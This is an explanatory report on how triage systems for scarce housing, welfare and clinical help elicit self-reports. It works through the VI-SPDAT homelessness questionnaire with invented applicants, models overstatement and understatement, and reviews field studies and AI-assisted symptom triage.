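# Eliciting honest self-reports when answers determine who receives scarce help

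## How scarce help is shared out on the basis of people's own answers

Housing offices, clinics and aid programmes often have less to give than their applicants need, and they decide who gets it largely by asking applicants about themselves. A self-report is what a person says about their own condition, history or needs, whether in speech, on a form or to a machine. In triage, staff or software then rank people by urgency or need to decide who gets help first, or at all. Some people overstate their need, while others understate it, often by leaving out whatever they find shameful or dangerous to tell.

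Homelessness services in North America are an unusually open example, because many of them use a questionnaire whose questions and points for each answer are public. The consulting firm OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions created this questionnaire, the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), in 2013 by combining two earlier tools. According to OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) Version 3 Workbook* (2020), the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was signalling at the time that it would require local services to use some tool for setting priorities, and many chose this one. OrgCode announced in December 2020 that it would phase the tool out, according to *Working with the VI-SPDAT* by the software company Bitfocus. Some counties have since replaced it, while other agencies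 still run their own copies.

### One applicant, seventeen points

Ana, an invented applicant, is 47 and has slept outdoors for fourteen months. She agrees to answer an outreach worker's questions. The interviewer could also have been a shelter employee or a volunteer. OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015), the second version of the form and the one most communities know, states that a self-reported survey needs no special training. OrgCode's 2020 guidance is stricter, saying that interviewers should have watched a training video and have local authorisation, and that outreach workers should wait until at least the third meeting to give the survey.

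The worker writes down Ana's name, date of birth and Social Security number. She explains that the questions usually take less than seven minutes, that Ana can answer with yes, no or one word and may skip any question, and where the agency will store the answers. She also says that there is no preferred answer and nothing Ana needs to conceal. The list of things to explain does not include how answers turn into points.

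27 questions follow, some in several parts, worth at most 17 points in total. The table shows what earns each point, what Ana scores with the answers she gives, and what she would score if she told the worker everything.

| Point | What earns it | Ana's answers | Full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 or older | 0 | 0 |
| Sleeping place | Anywhere but a shelter, transitional housing or a safe haven | 1 | 1 |
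| Time homeless | A year or more without a break, or four or more episodes in three years | 1 | 1 |
| Emergency services | Four or more contacts in six months with emergency rooms, ambulances, hospital wards, crisis services, police or jail | 1 | 1 |
| Risk of harm | Attacked since becoming homeless, or threatened or tried to harm self or others in the last year | 0 | 0 |
| Legal issues | A matter that may bring jail, fines or trouble renting | 0 | 0 |
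| Exploitation | Someone forces or tricks the person, or the person does risky things such as running drugs or selling sex | 0 | 1 |
| Money | Somebody thinks the person owes them money, or the person has no income | 0 | 0 |
| Daily activity | No planned activities beyond survival that bring happiness | 0 | 0 |
| Self-care | Cannot manage basic needs such as washing and eating | 0 | 0 |
| Relationships | A broken or abusive relationship, or family or friends, helped cause the homelessness | 1 | 1 |
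| Physical health | Any of six items, including chronic organ disease, disability, pregnancy and avoiding care | 1 | 1 |
| Substance use | Drink or drugs have cost the person a place to stay, or will make it hard to keep one | 0 | 1 |
| Mental health | Mental illness, head injury or disability has cost the person housing, or mental health or brain issues would make living independently hard | 0 | 1 |
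| Tri-morbidity | A point on all three of the rows above | 0 | 1 |
| Medication | Skips, misuses or sells prescribed medicine | 0 | 1 |
| Abuse and trauma | Abuse or other trauma caused the current homelessness | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 5 | 11 |

Ana tells the worker that a relationship broke down but leaves out that the man beat her. She also doesn't mention her drinking, her depression, the pills she has stopped taking, or someone at the camp who forces her to hand over money. She answers no to some of these questions and declines others, but her score is the same either way because a refusal also earns no points on them. The five omissions lower her score by six points, because she also loses the tri-morbidity point.

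For a total of 0 to 3, the form recommends no housing intervention. For 4 to 7 it recommends an assessment for rapid re-housing, which is short-term help, and for 8 or more an assessment for permanent supportive housing, which is a long-term home with support services. Ana's 5 puts her in the middle band, while her 11 would have put her well inside the top one.

In principle, a second assessment could correct this. *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (National Low Income Housing Coalition, 2025) describes how, in many places, people with higher scores go on to a longer assessment, the full SPDAT. Trained staff carry it out and can draw on observation, documents and, with consent, what other professionals know. But it is much more likely to catch people who overstated their needs than people who understated them, because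 those who understated them may never reach it. Their only safeguard is a staff member who doubts their answers, in which case the *VI-SPDAT Manual* (Community Solutions and OrgCode, 2014) recommends the full assessment. The manual also lets communities refer people on the short score alone, though it describes this as less precise.

OrgCode has long insisted that the score should be used to inform decisions, not to determine them, but communities seem to have relied on the cut-offs more than that suggests. Using records from 16 US communities between 2015 and 2018, Petry, Hsu and colleagues (2021) found that communities appeared to follow the scoring guidelines when they matched people to housing.

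The cut-offs would matter less if there were enough homes. Permanent housing was available for 9% of people experiencing homelessness in 2025, according to a National Alliance to End Homelessness report that Kimura (2026) summarises in *Report Details Severe Shortage of Housing for People Experiencing Homelessness*. Fewer than 1% of Continuums of Care, the local bodies that coordinate homelessness services, had enough for everyone. The ordinary rental market offers little relief because affordable homes are scarcest for the poorest Americans, although some low-income units stand vacant, as the Associated Press reported in *The poorest in the US can't find housing even as low-income* (2026). HUD has repeatedly sought funding cuts that would take housing assistance from 100,000 or more formerly homeless people, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Five Ways HUD's Continuum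 of Care Funding Notices Would Undermine Effective Homelessness Solutions* (2026). With so few homes available, a high score gets an applicant a place in a queue, and an extra point for one applicant moves another down.

### Why agencies ask at all

The most obvious reason to rely on people's own answers, despite the stakes, is that interviews are quick. When OrgCode tested the third version of the questionnaire on almost 800 homeless people, an interview took 8.5 minutes on average. Community Solutions and OrgCode compare the process to emergency department triage after a mass-casualty event, where staff must rank everyone quickly and leave careful examination to the doctor.

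Self-report also lets anyone, trained or not, ask the questions and, at least in theory, get the same result. An explicit aim of the 2014 manual is that applicants should be able to complete the form with anyone, not only with staff who know their history. Someone who arrived last week then competes on the same terms as someone the shelter has known for years. The first version still had interviewers score what they saw, such as poor hygiene or signs of drug use. The second version dropped those items, so the same form also worked over the telephone.

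Some needs leave no other trace, so agencies would have to rely on people's own answers however large their budgets. Emergency room visits and nights in jail appear in administrative records, the data that hospitals, jails and other agencies already hold about a person. Pain and fear mostly do not, and neither does violence at home that the victim has never reported. The first version of the questionnaire gave a point for abuse or trauma for which the person had not sought help, which almost by definition no agency has on file, so the worker can learn about it only if Ana tells them.

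OrgCode has become more cautious about relying on self-reports. In 2015 it described the VI-SPDAT as a quick way to determine whether a client's acuity, meaning the severity of their need, was high, moderate or low. By 2020 it was writing that "acuity cannot be determined by self-report alone", and it allowed staff to fill in answers from their own database as long as they told applicants and let them correct mistakes. The later position is more defensible, but it fits poorly with a score that still uses the same cut-offs.

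### The parts of an answer

A reported score has four parts:

reported score = true score + error + overstatement − understatement

The true score is what a person would get if they understood every question, remembered everything and told all of it, but even this score is only a stand-in for need. Homelessness services in most of the United States try to help the worst-off first. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes this principle alongside two others: helping those who will end up best off, and helping those who will gain most. Das treats the VI-SPDAT score as a proxy for how badly off someone is and notes concerns about its validity. Even perfectly honest answers could therefore rank people wrongly, and better questioning would not fix this because the fault is in the scoring.

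Error covers honest mistakes of memory and understanding, and it can push a score either way. Forgetting matters most near a threshold. Someone who forgets one of four hospital visits loses the whole emergency-services point, but forgetting one of nine changes nothing. Community Solutions and OrgCode tell interviewers to count back the six months aloud and to use a landmark such as New Year's Day. Misunderstandings are harder to fix because the rules are more detailed than the questions. Under the 2014 manual, going to the emergency room to get warm does not count as a visit. A police officer's greeting does not count as contact with the police, but a threat of a ticket does.

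The overall size of this error is hard to estimate, but a study of Utah records from 2014 to 2022 gives some idea. It covered 7,169 people who had taken the VI-SPDAT and 4,526 who had taken the full SPDAT. NLIHC reports that the short form had poor internal reliability, meaning that its items did not consistently measure the same thing, whereas the full version did well. Results were also more consistent when the same provider did the reassessment. The researchers attribute this to familiarity and more open communication, which is plausible but a guess. Consistent answers can still be false, since an applicant may hide the same thing every time. NLIHC also mentions concerns about how consistent VI-SPDAT scores are across racial groups.

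Overstatement and understatement differ from error because the person knows the true answer, or could give it, but reports something else. For Ana the sum is 11 + 0 + 0 − 6 = 5. She is in a queue with three other invented applicants, Ben, Carla and Dev, for two supportive homes that go to the highest scores.

| Applicant | True score | Reported score | Gets a home on true scores | Gets a home on reported scores |
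|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 11 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Ben | 9 | 7 | Yes | No |
| Carla | 6 | 9 | No | Yes |
| Dev | 5 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Average | 7.75 | 7.75 | | |

Ana and Ben leave out eight points between them, and Carla and Dev add eight, so the average is exactly right. The share of applicants at 8 or above is also right, at half in both columns. An official could safely use the reported scores to estimate how much need there was in town, yet both homes go to the wrong people. Either pair's misreporting would misdirect a home on its own. Dev would get the home that should go to Ben if only Carla and Dev misreported, and Carla would get the one that should go to Ana if only Ana and Ben did.

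### Surveys and triage

Suppose a university team had asked Ana the same 27 questions on an unsigned form, to estimate how many homeless people in the county drink heavily. She might still have hidden her drinking because of what survey researchers call social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. But her answers would have had no consequences for her, and the team would have needed only the total to be right, so errors that cancelled out would not have mattered. If the team knew from other evidence that, say, one heavy drinker in five denies it, it could have corrected the total.

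The outreach worker cannot correct for denial as a survey can. Knowing that one heavy drinker in five denies it does not tell her whether Ana is denying it, and she has to give Ana a score. She cannot offer anonymity either, because someone will eventually have to find Ana to give her housing. That is why the form includes her name and Social Security number and ends with a request for a photograph. Unlike answers to the survey, Ana's answers also affect whether she gets help. Saying yes to the drinking question adds a point to her score, which could get her a home. Ana does not know that, and she could reasonably suppose that a yes would count against her, since the question is whether drinking will make it hard for her to stay housed.

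In the first script that Community Solutions and OrgCode suggested, interviewers tell applicants that by being dishonest "really you are just being dishonest with yourself". That would be fair enough in a private consultation if there were help for everyone, but in a queue a false answer mostly harms someone else.

Most techniques for getting honest answers to sensitive questions (those whose true answer may bring shame, punishment or loss) come from survey research. Their designers assumed that respondents were anonymous and had nothing to gain from their answers. Only some of the techniques can be carried over to triage, and evidence that one improves a survey estimate does not show that it would have found Ana.

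### Two kinds of AI triage system

Software increasingly asks the questions as well as scoring the answers. By 2014, thirteen vendors of homelessness databases had built the VI-SPDAT into their products, but the software did little more than sum the points. An AI triage system questions people or reads their statements, then produces an urgency level, a score or a referral.

Such systems come in two kinds, and Symptomate, a free public website for checking medical symptoms, ran one of each side by side in 2025. Staff at Infermedica, the company behind Symptomate, compared the two across 116,890 completed sessions in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026). One kind, the structured questionnaire, asks closed questions. After each answer, a statistical engine with a knowledge base of more than 900 diseases and 1,800 symptoms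 revises the probability of each condition and picks the most informative next question. It then recommends one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance.

In the conversational version, the user types freely, and a large language model replies and asks follow-up questions. The model picks out symptoms from the text and passes them to the same statistical engine, which sets the urgency level. Other conversational systems let the language model judge urgency, which Marecka and colleagues consider risky because such models can invent medical information and often cannot explain their conclusions. Even the more cautious design adds a source of error, because the software can misread an honest answer. In Infermedica's own preliminary checks on 2,500 messages, 73% of what the model extracted was correct.

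The chat collected more information than the questionnaire. The median chat took 8 minutes 21 seconds, against 4 minutes 25 seconds for the questionnaire, and collected 36 pieces of medical evidence instead of 32. Some 13.3% of chat users reported a stressful situation, against 1% of questionnaire users, probably in large part because only the chat included an open question about recent changes in the user's life. Reports of suicidal thoughts, the most sensitive item, hardly differed between the two (2.3% and 2.5%). Users also chose their own version, and only 54% of those who started a chat finished it, against 73% for the questionnaire, so the chat figures may reflect people who were more willing to talk. Nobody checked the answers against medical records, so it is unclear whether the longer reports were also more accurate.

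Symptomate's users also do not compete for help. The site is not part of any health system and gives only advice, so a visitor who exaggerates gets worse advice but does not take anyone else's place. In that respect, its users are more like the people filling in the university's unsigned form than like Ana.

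## Overstating need to qualify

In the invented housing queue, Carla and Dev each got a home by exaggerating, an incentive that Symptomate's visitors don't have. Whether someone overstates their need depends largely on what they would gain, how likely they are to be caught, the penalty if they are, how much lying bothers them, and what they believe other applicants are doing.

### What a false answer is worth

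Leaving other applicants aside for the moment, someone comes out ahead by lying if

(1 − c) × g × V > c × L + m

V is what the help is worth to the applicant, and g is how much lying raises their chance of getting it. The chance of getting caught is c, and L is what the applicant then loses. The last term, m, is how bad the applicant would feel about lying, in the same units as V.

Suppose a place is worth 100 units, lying raises the chance of getting one from zero to a half, and the agency catches one liar in ten and fines them 20 units. The expected gain from lying is then 45 and the expected loss is 2 + m, where m is the person's moral cost, so anyone with m below 43 gains by lying. If the agency caught half of all liars, the expected gain would be 25 and the expected loss 10 + m, so only people with m below 15 would gain. Because checking both lowers the expected gain and raises the expected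 loss, agencies that want to remove the gain from lying often begin with audits.

The deterrence model, which economists first developed for crime and tax evasion, predicts that nearly everyone will lie when nobody checks. *Threats, Pledges, and Asset Misreporting* (Prima, Feeny and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 599 applicants for welfare benefits in 26 Indonesian villages. The government had recently begun to let households in some districts apply by reporting their own assets, which it had little capacity to verify. The researchers gave each participant a sealed envelope with pictures of eight or ten assets, such as a motorcycle, a goat or a gold bar, and a form modelled on the official one. Participants' earnings depended on what they reported. The researchers expected under-reporting to be the norm unless something on the form discouraged it, but only 28% reported fewer assets than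 they held.

Some participants got a form that warned of checks and a penalty for failing them, others had to sign an honesty pledge, and others got both. The warning made under-reporting significantly less likely, while the pledge did not. The two together worked less well than the warning alone. The stakes were small and the assets were only pictures, so the 28% is a poor guide to what the same people would do on a real application. Still, the experiment suggests that many people's moral objection to lying is strong enough to keep them honest, and that signing a form does little to strengthen it.

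An appeal to conscience can even do harm. In October 2004 the United States lost half its flu vaccine supply, and health authorities asked healthy younger adults to go without. *Short on shots* (de Janvry, Sadoulet and Villas-Boas, 2010) reports an experiment run during the shortage on a California university campus with 69 departments. Ten departments received an email with the dates of the few remaining vaccination clinics, seven received the same email with an added appeal to people outside the priority groups to go without the vaccine, and the other 52 received nothing. People at the clinic had to sign a statement that they belonged to a priority group, but staff did not ask which group or require proof.

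Vaccinations rose by 17%, and all the extra doses went to people outside the priority groups. The appeal led some eligible people to stay away and increased cheating among ineligible people. More than twice as many people as the researchers had predicted gave their age as 65, the age at which everyone qualified, while only about half as many as predicted gave an age from 61 to 64. One possible reason is that the email with the appeal also described the priority groups in detail, so people could see what to claim. Only seven departments received the appeal, so the size of its effect is uncertain, but the excess of people reporting an age of 65 is hard to explain unless some lied.

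### Twenty places and a hundred applicants

An office has 20 places and 100 applicants, 20 of them in severe need. If everyone answers truthfully, those 20 get the places. If a quarter of the other 80 also claim severe need, the office has 40 claimants it cannot tell apart, and it draws 20 of them by lot. Each claimant has a one-in-two chance, so on average 10 of the severe cases get a place and the other 10 places go to people who overstated their need. The table shows what happens as more of the 80 overstate their need.

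| Others who claim severe need | Claimants | Chance of a place per claimant | Severe cases served, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 4 | 24 | 83% | 17 |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 10 |
| 40 | 60 | 33% | 7 |
| 80 | 100 | 20% | 4 |

In the bottom row, asking applicants about their need did not help the office, because drawing lots among all 100 would also have served four severe cases on average.

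Elena is one of the 60 people without severe need who still tell the truth when 20 others lie. Her honest answer gives her no chance of help. If she claimed severe need, she would be one of 41 claimants and have a 49% chance. If nobody else had lied, she would have been one of 21 claimants and had a 95% chance. Exaggeration by others therefore reduces the gain from lying, so a purely selfish applicant would feel less tempted as it spread.

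The harm to people in severe need falls faster, however. If Elena alone lied, she would gain 0.95 of a place on average, all of it from them. If 20 others were already lying, she would take only 0.24 of a place from people in severe need, and the rest of her gain would come from other liars. She may also reason that 10 places are going to applicants no worse off than she is, and that half of what she gives up by staying honest goes to them. She only has to believe that many people lie for this to influence her, so a rumour could start the lying in a queue where everyone had been honest.

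People in severe need who told the truth and qualified also come under pressure to overstate. Suppose the office has too many claimants, so it adds a box for people whose lives are in danger and serves them first. If the 20 applicants who overstated their need tick that box, the severe cases get nothing unless they tick it too, which returns them to the even odds they had before. A points system creates the same pressure in smaller steps. Even if Ben had given a full and honest account, he would have scored a point below Dev's inflated total, so he would have had to exaggerate too to keep his home.

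### Evidence from welfare programmes

In countries where most people work informally, governments have no reliable record of incomes. Many instead use housing and belongings to predict who is poor, an approach called proxy-means testing. Applicants can overstate their need by hiding a car, or understate it by claiming a toilet they do not have.

Mexico's Oportunidades programme paid poor families on condition that their children went to school. When it started in the countryside under an earlier name, the payments came to about 26% of what beneficiary families had been spending, according to Martinelli (2009), in *Subsidios condicionales a los pobres*. In 2002 the programme expanded to cities, where it advertised registration offices that would stay open for two months. Applicants gave their address and answered questions about their household, and staff calculated a poverty index from the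 answers. In the following weeks staff visited the homes of those who seemed eligible, checked their answers and made a final decision.

In *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, Martinelli and Parker (2009) compared people's answers with independent records from the visits and found a great deal of misreporting in both directions. The economist Chris Blattman lists the shares of misreporting for individual goods in *On the Top Ten list of things I wish I'd thought of*.

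| Owners who said they had none | Share | Non-owners who said they had one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83% | Toilet | 39% |
| Truck | 82% | Tap water | 32% |
| Video recorder | 80% | Gas stove | 29% |
| Satellite television | 74% | Concrete floor | 25% |
| Gas boiler | 73% | Refrigerator | 12% |
| Telephone | 73% | | |
| Washing machine | 53% | | |

Larger benefits led people to hide more possessions and make fewer false claims of ownership, as the inequality above predicts when V rises. Martinelli and Parker attribute the false claims to embarrassment, which is also a common reason for understating other kinds of need. Some could be misunderstandings, since a family that shares a neighbour's toilet might reasonably say it has one.

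The programme visited only applicants whose own answers made them look eligible, so the percentages may not hold for all applicants. Car owners who admitted to having a car were less likely to get a visit, so a disproportionate share of the owners visited had denied having one. That probably makes hiding a car look more common than it was. Families that falsely claimed to have a toilet were also less likely to be visited, so the true share of false claims may well be higher than 39%.

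Martinelli worries more about families who claim goods they lack than about those who hide goods they own. Staff can spot a hidden car during the home visit and correct the record. But a poor family that falsely claims a toilet and a concrete floor may score too high to get a visit, so nobody discovers the mistake. He sees no easy solution, because the goods whose absence best identifies the poor are also the ones people are ashamed to lack.

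He proposes giving each item a weight that reflects how often people misreport it. Suppose, for example, that 10% of applicants own a vehicle, that 80% of those owners deny it, and that nobody else claims to have one. Then 98 applicants in 100 say they have no vehicle, and 8 of them are lying. A "no" lowers the probability of ownership only from 10% to about 8%, so it should hardly count as evidence of poverty, while a "yes" is very strong evidence against it. Such weights would improve the list of beneficiaries overall, but they would not help staff work out which 8 of the 98 had lied.

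A study in Indonesia tests more cleanly how the stakes affect answers, because chance determined who faced them. Every three years or so, government interviewers visit the poorer part of the population, about 25 million households, to collect the data used to decide who gets benefits. The formula is secret, but people can guess from the questions which possessions might count against them. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues persuaded the government to vary two questions at random between provinces in the 2015 census. In half the provinces, interviewers asked whether the household had a flat-screen television, and in the others they asked how many rooms it had. A separate draw determined whether they asked about active SIM cards or a modern toilet. The government did not use the answers to these questions to pick beneficiaries,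 but it did not tell the public this.

About six months later, the national statistics agency asked all four questions in its regular household survey, which plays no part in deciding benefits. J-PAL's *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies* reports a sample of 297,276 households in 34 provinces. Households in provinces where the census had asked the television question were 15% less likely to report a flat-screen television. The difference had disappeared a year later. The questions about rooms, toilets and SIM cards had no detectable effect at any point.

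Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96% of the drop in reported television ownership was a change in what people said, and retailers' figures showed no fall in sales. The number of active SIM cards did not change detectably either, although that estimate is less precise. People could in principle have stopped buying televisions to look poor, since the system would have worked like a tax of about 15% on their spending if they had fully understood the formula.

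People changed their answers even though the survey could not affect them, presumably because they had learned from the census that televisions mattered and did not trust the government to keep the two exercises apart. A benefits system could therefore distort official poverty statistics even if the statisticians have nothing to do with it. The experiment does not show how many people lied in the census, because the researchers compared answers to the later survey. Only one of the four questions produced a reaction, and that reaction was temporary, so it would be wrong to assume that people conceal everything an official asks about.

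In South Sudan, people who had fled their homes reported eating very little. In surveys in Somalia, 45% of displaced households had reported eating less food than a person needs to survive, which would normally mean far more deaths from starvation than the available evidence suggested. In the World Bank study *A Light-Touch Method to Improve Accurate Reporting of IDP’s Food Consumption*, Kaplan, Pape and Walsh (2018) suspected that some people were under-reporting in the hope of aid. In 2017 they added three things to the interviews of a random half of 4,145 displaced households and 781 others. Interviewers first asked for honest information and explained its importance. Before the food questions, they told a short story about a man who lies to a friend who needs money for his sick son's medicine, and asked whether the lie was acceptable. Then they asked when the household had last had a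 meal, and when it had last eaten each of four kinds of food.

The package mattered most among those who reported the least food, as we would expect if people were hiding food. At the tenth percentile of displaced households, the reported weight of food was about 41% higher with the package than without it, and the number of different foods was about 18% higher. Near the top of the distribution, there was no clear difference. Average calories did not change. The effect was mostly absent among households that had not been displaced, which had less reason to expect aid.

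This fits strategic under-reporting but does not prove it, since nobody measured what the households actually ate. The questions about each kind of food may have helped people remember, and because interviewers used all three additions together, Kaplan and colleagues could not separate better recall from greater honesty. The effect was weaker in the other households, which counts against the memory explanation, but there were only 781 of them, so the comparison is shaky. When the researchers removed the most extreme reports, the 41% effect shrank to about 11% and was no longer statistically significant, although a clearer effect of about 15% remained at the twenty-fifth percentile. The honesty pledge that failed in Indonesia and the vaccine appeal that backfired are further reasons to doubt that the request for honesty caused the effect.

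### Evidence from clinics

A patient who wants an earlier appointment has the same reason to overstate as someone applying for money. Some primary care clinics in Sweden have patients describe their symptoms in an automated chat before they reach a nurse or doctor. The software chooses its questions based on earlier answers and gives staff a report listing the symptoms, their urgency and possible diagnoses. Staff still decide what care the patient gets.

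Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, interviewed 14 health professionals and 12 patients who had used the triage application. Patients faced so many questions that they feared they would never get through to a professional, and they exaggerated their symptoms to get a higher priority. Professionals recognised the problem. One patient expected that the wrong answers would lead only to a website with sleep advice, and said "it's easy to think that you have to exaggerate your problems". That patient was going by earlier experiences rather than knowledge of how the software set priorities. Patients could therefore exaggerate even when a clinic's system is fair, because they remember an unfair one.

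Family doctors' practices in England increasingly require patients to fill in an online form before they can book an appointment. Brenman, Spitters and colleagues (2026), in *Choreographing Triage*, spent about 600 hours observing three practices between 2022 and 2024. In one, a single doctor could have to sort more than 300 requests in a day. Patients said they had learned to signal urgency with terms such as "severe mental illness" or "complex patient", or through the photographs they attached. One patient ignored the questions and filled every field with the same sentence in capital letters, saying she needed to see someone.

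The doctors had also learned to be wary of taking shocking descriptions at face value, and they tried to decode this language. One read a graphic account of vomiting blood as an attempt to find out whether the doctor would call back. Housing staff would make the same adjustment to Ben's answers if they assumed that everyone added a point or two. In medicine this is dangerous because some of the shocking reports are true.

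Archer, Kessler and colleagues (2026), in *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*, interviewed 20 practitioners and 21 patients from practices in and around Bristol. Some practitioners had noticed patients exaggerating to get an earlier appointment, and some patients said they used certain words or phrases to get one. One woman said, laughing, that she had to "bend" the form to make it work, and that saying she was having a hard time seemed to get her a doctor's appointment. Other patients wrote very little because they did not know who would read it, and practitioners worried that this led them to underestimate the risk to those patients. Practitioners therefore could not tell from the form alone whether a patient had overstated or understated their need.

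Overstating can also backfire in one kind of form that Brenman and colleagues saw. Certain answers trigger a warning label, and the software can then send the patient to a hospital emergency department before anyone at the practice has read the request. Patients who want to see their own doctor this week therefore have to seem ill enough to get an appointment without seeming so ill that the software sends them to hospital.

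South African emergency centres give each patient a colour for urgency. Red patients should get care immediately, orange within 10 minutes, yellow within an hour and green within four hours. For *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services*, Pather, Mash and van Hoving (2025) interviewed 20 senior clinicians who ran such centres. The clinicians described patients who had worked out that reporting collapse, chest pain, palpitations or shortness of breath would move them from green to yellow or orange. One described patients who arrived limp in a wheelchair, then got up and took an ordinary seat as soon as the nurse had given them a colour.

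The doctors usually noticed this during the consultation, but treating the patient was easier than arguing about how urgent the case had been. In the terms used above, c was high, but L was close to zero and detection came too late to take away the gain. Nurses sometimes overstated urgency too, giving a more urgent colour to relatives, acquaintances or people who were getting upset. Staff at one centre believed that 60% of their yellow patients were really green. That figure includes honest triage mistakes and favours from nurses as well as invented symptoms, so it is a poor measure of how many patients lied.

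The interviews and observation done in clinics show that patients in all three countries exaggerate to get care sooner, and how they do it, but not how often. Steerling and Archer and their colleagues spoke to small groups of volunteers, Pather and colleagues heard only from clinicians, and Brenman and colleagues watched requests arrive without checking them against the patients' condition.

### If cheating is rare

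One objection is that most people are honest, and that officials who look for cheats will insult the needy. There is evidence that most people are honest. Most participants in the Indonesian envelope experiment did not under-report. Even in Mexico, nearly half of the washing machine owners whom staff visited had admitted to owning one, and Martinelli concluded that, apart from a few goods, hiding was far from complete.

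A study in Liberia points the same way. Blattman, Jamison and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the measurement error*, were following 999 very poor young men in Monrovia, many of them involved in theft or drugs. For a random sample of about 7% of the later survey interviews, local staff spent several hours with each man on four days, building trust and bringing up the same topics in conversation. The survey answers on theft, marijuana, gambling and homelessness matched what staff concluded about 80% of the time. But the men under-reported small expenses, such as charging a phone, and those who had received neither cash nor therapy from the project did so the most. Blattman and colleagues think these men may have hoped to look poor enough for a future programme, though forgetfulness could explain some of the gap. They warn against generalising from their results, and one reason for caution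 here is that the survey did not decide who got anything.

Even rare overstating can do a lot of harm when many people apply for few places, because the number of false claims depends on how many people are in a position to lie. In the example with 100 applicants, if 5% of the 80 without severe need overstate it, the office still serves about 17 of the 20 severe cases. Now suppose 1,000 people apply for the same 20 places, again with 20 severe cases among them. If 5% of the other 980 claim severe need, they add 49 false claims, and the office serves only about 6 of the severe cases. The other 14 or so places go to people who overstated their need.

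The insult is still a fair concern. In that larger group, 931 people without severe need told the truth, and so did all 20 severe cases. An office that treated all 69 claimants as suspects would be wrong about the 20 it most needs to help.

### If exaggeration is reasonable

The other objection is that people do exaggerate but aren't wrong to do so. Kaplan and colleagues call misreporting a reasonable response to extreme vulnerability. Patients in England and Sweden could make a similar argument, since many had described their problem in ordinary terms, or expected to, and believed that this would get them a web link instead of an appointment. Some Bristol patients felt fobbed off when a practice answered them with a message. In the practices that Brenman and colleagues observed, patients could not reply to a triage decision through the same channel unless the doctor had allowed it, so they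 had to make their whole case in the first message.

Part of what looks like exaggeration is people learning which words lead a busy reader to the right conclusion. A woman who is struggling and learns to write that she is having a hard time has not overstated her need by the definition used here, and a clinic that tried to stop her would get worse information. Inventing chest pain is overstatement, because it leads the nurse to rank the patient above people who are in more danger.

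Even inventing symptoms is easier to understand when the result of answering honestly is bad enough. At one South African hospital, green patients often waited more than 16 hours, four times the target. At the same kind of centre, clinicians described green patients who died in the waiting area or after staff sent them home, so the colour assigned was sometimes wrong. But orange patients at the first hospital were already waiting an average of two to four hours for care they should have had within ten minutes. Anyone who got into that group by inventing symptoms made people with real chest pain wait longer.

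The argument that overstating is reasonable also leaves out people who don't know what to say. One practitioner in a very deprived part of the Bristol area told Archer and colleagues that patients who could not read well, or whose first language was not English, were probably missing out because they did not know how to complete the form properly. If an appointment depends on the right phrase, each patient who learns it may be acting sensibly, but confident and practised patients still move ahead of others who are equally ill.

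So the objection defends the patients well but not the arrangement. It does suggest that plain statements can work where staff have time to respond. In one practice, Brenman and colleagues watched a man arrive at the front desk unhappy with a telephone appointment. He told the receptionist that he was getting stressed and could not manage on the phone when stressed. She ran upstairs and found that the doctor could see him in person, and he left ten minutes later thanking her. He had not needed to invent a symptom, but the exchange took the receptionist's full attention, and staff worried that with too many like it they would lose control over who got the doctors' time.

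## Understating need, and how disclosure differs between groups

Ana's silence lowered her score by six points and lost her a home. The inequality that explains why Carla and Dev exaggerated cannot explain Ana's false answers, because they gained her nothing from the housing office. The inequality leaves out the ways a true answer can hurt the person who gives it.

### Why people hide what would help them

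Someone will reveal a need if

g × V > p × H + s

V is again what the help is worth to the applicant, and g is how much they believe a true answer will raise their chance of getting it. p is how likely they think it is that the answer will reach someone who will use it against them, and H is the harm that would follow. s is the burden of simply giving the answer.

Suppose a home is worth 100 units to a mother who drinks, and she believes that admitting it would raise her chance of getting one by 50 percentage points, an expected gain of 50 units. She also sees a 5% chance that the interviewer will tell child-protection services and she will lose her children, which she values as a loss of 1,000 units. The expected loss is also 50, so a little shame is enough to keep her quiet. An immigrant without papers might reason the same way about deportation, and someone who carries drugs for a dealer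 might reason the same way about the police. VI-SPDAT interviewers ask about running drugs and selling sex after writing down the person's name and Social Security number, so the fear is understandable whatever the agency's rules on sharing data. Service providers in several communities have complained that recent immigrants, people fleeing violent partners and members of tribal communities get scores too low for their situation, according to studies that Petry and colleagues review.

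Ana's main problem may be g, which is negative if she thinks admitting to drinking counts against her. In that case, no promise of confidentiality will persuade her to mention it. Some applicants have good reason to think problems count against them. Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data*, quote an assessor in Minnesota who recalled that staff used to tell people not to have any problems if they wanted a place. Applicants who learned that rule now hide the problems that would help them get one. Another assessor thought some questions seemed incriminating and that people held back even after she had explained them.

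Agencies could correct g by telling applicants which answers earn points. But the Californian email that described the priority groups for flu vaccine seems to have shown ineligible people what to claim, and if a housing office explained its scoring to Ana, Dev would learn it too.

Describing an assault can be painful even for someone who feels no shame about it, so shame is only part of s. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the VI-SPDAT interview took 45 minutes, about five times as long as in OrgCode's own test. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) reports that former clients there told focus groups such a long and detailed interview could retraumatise people.

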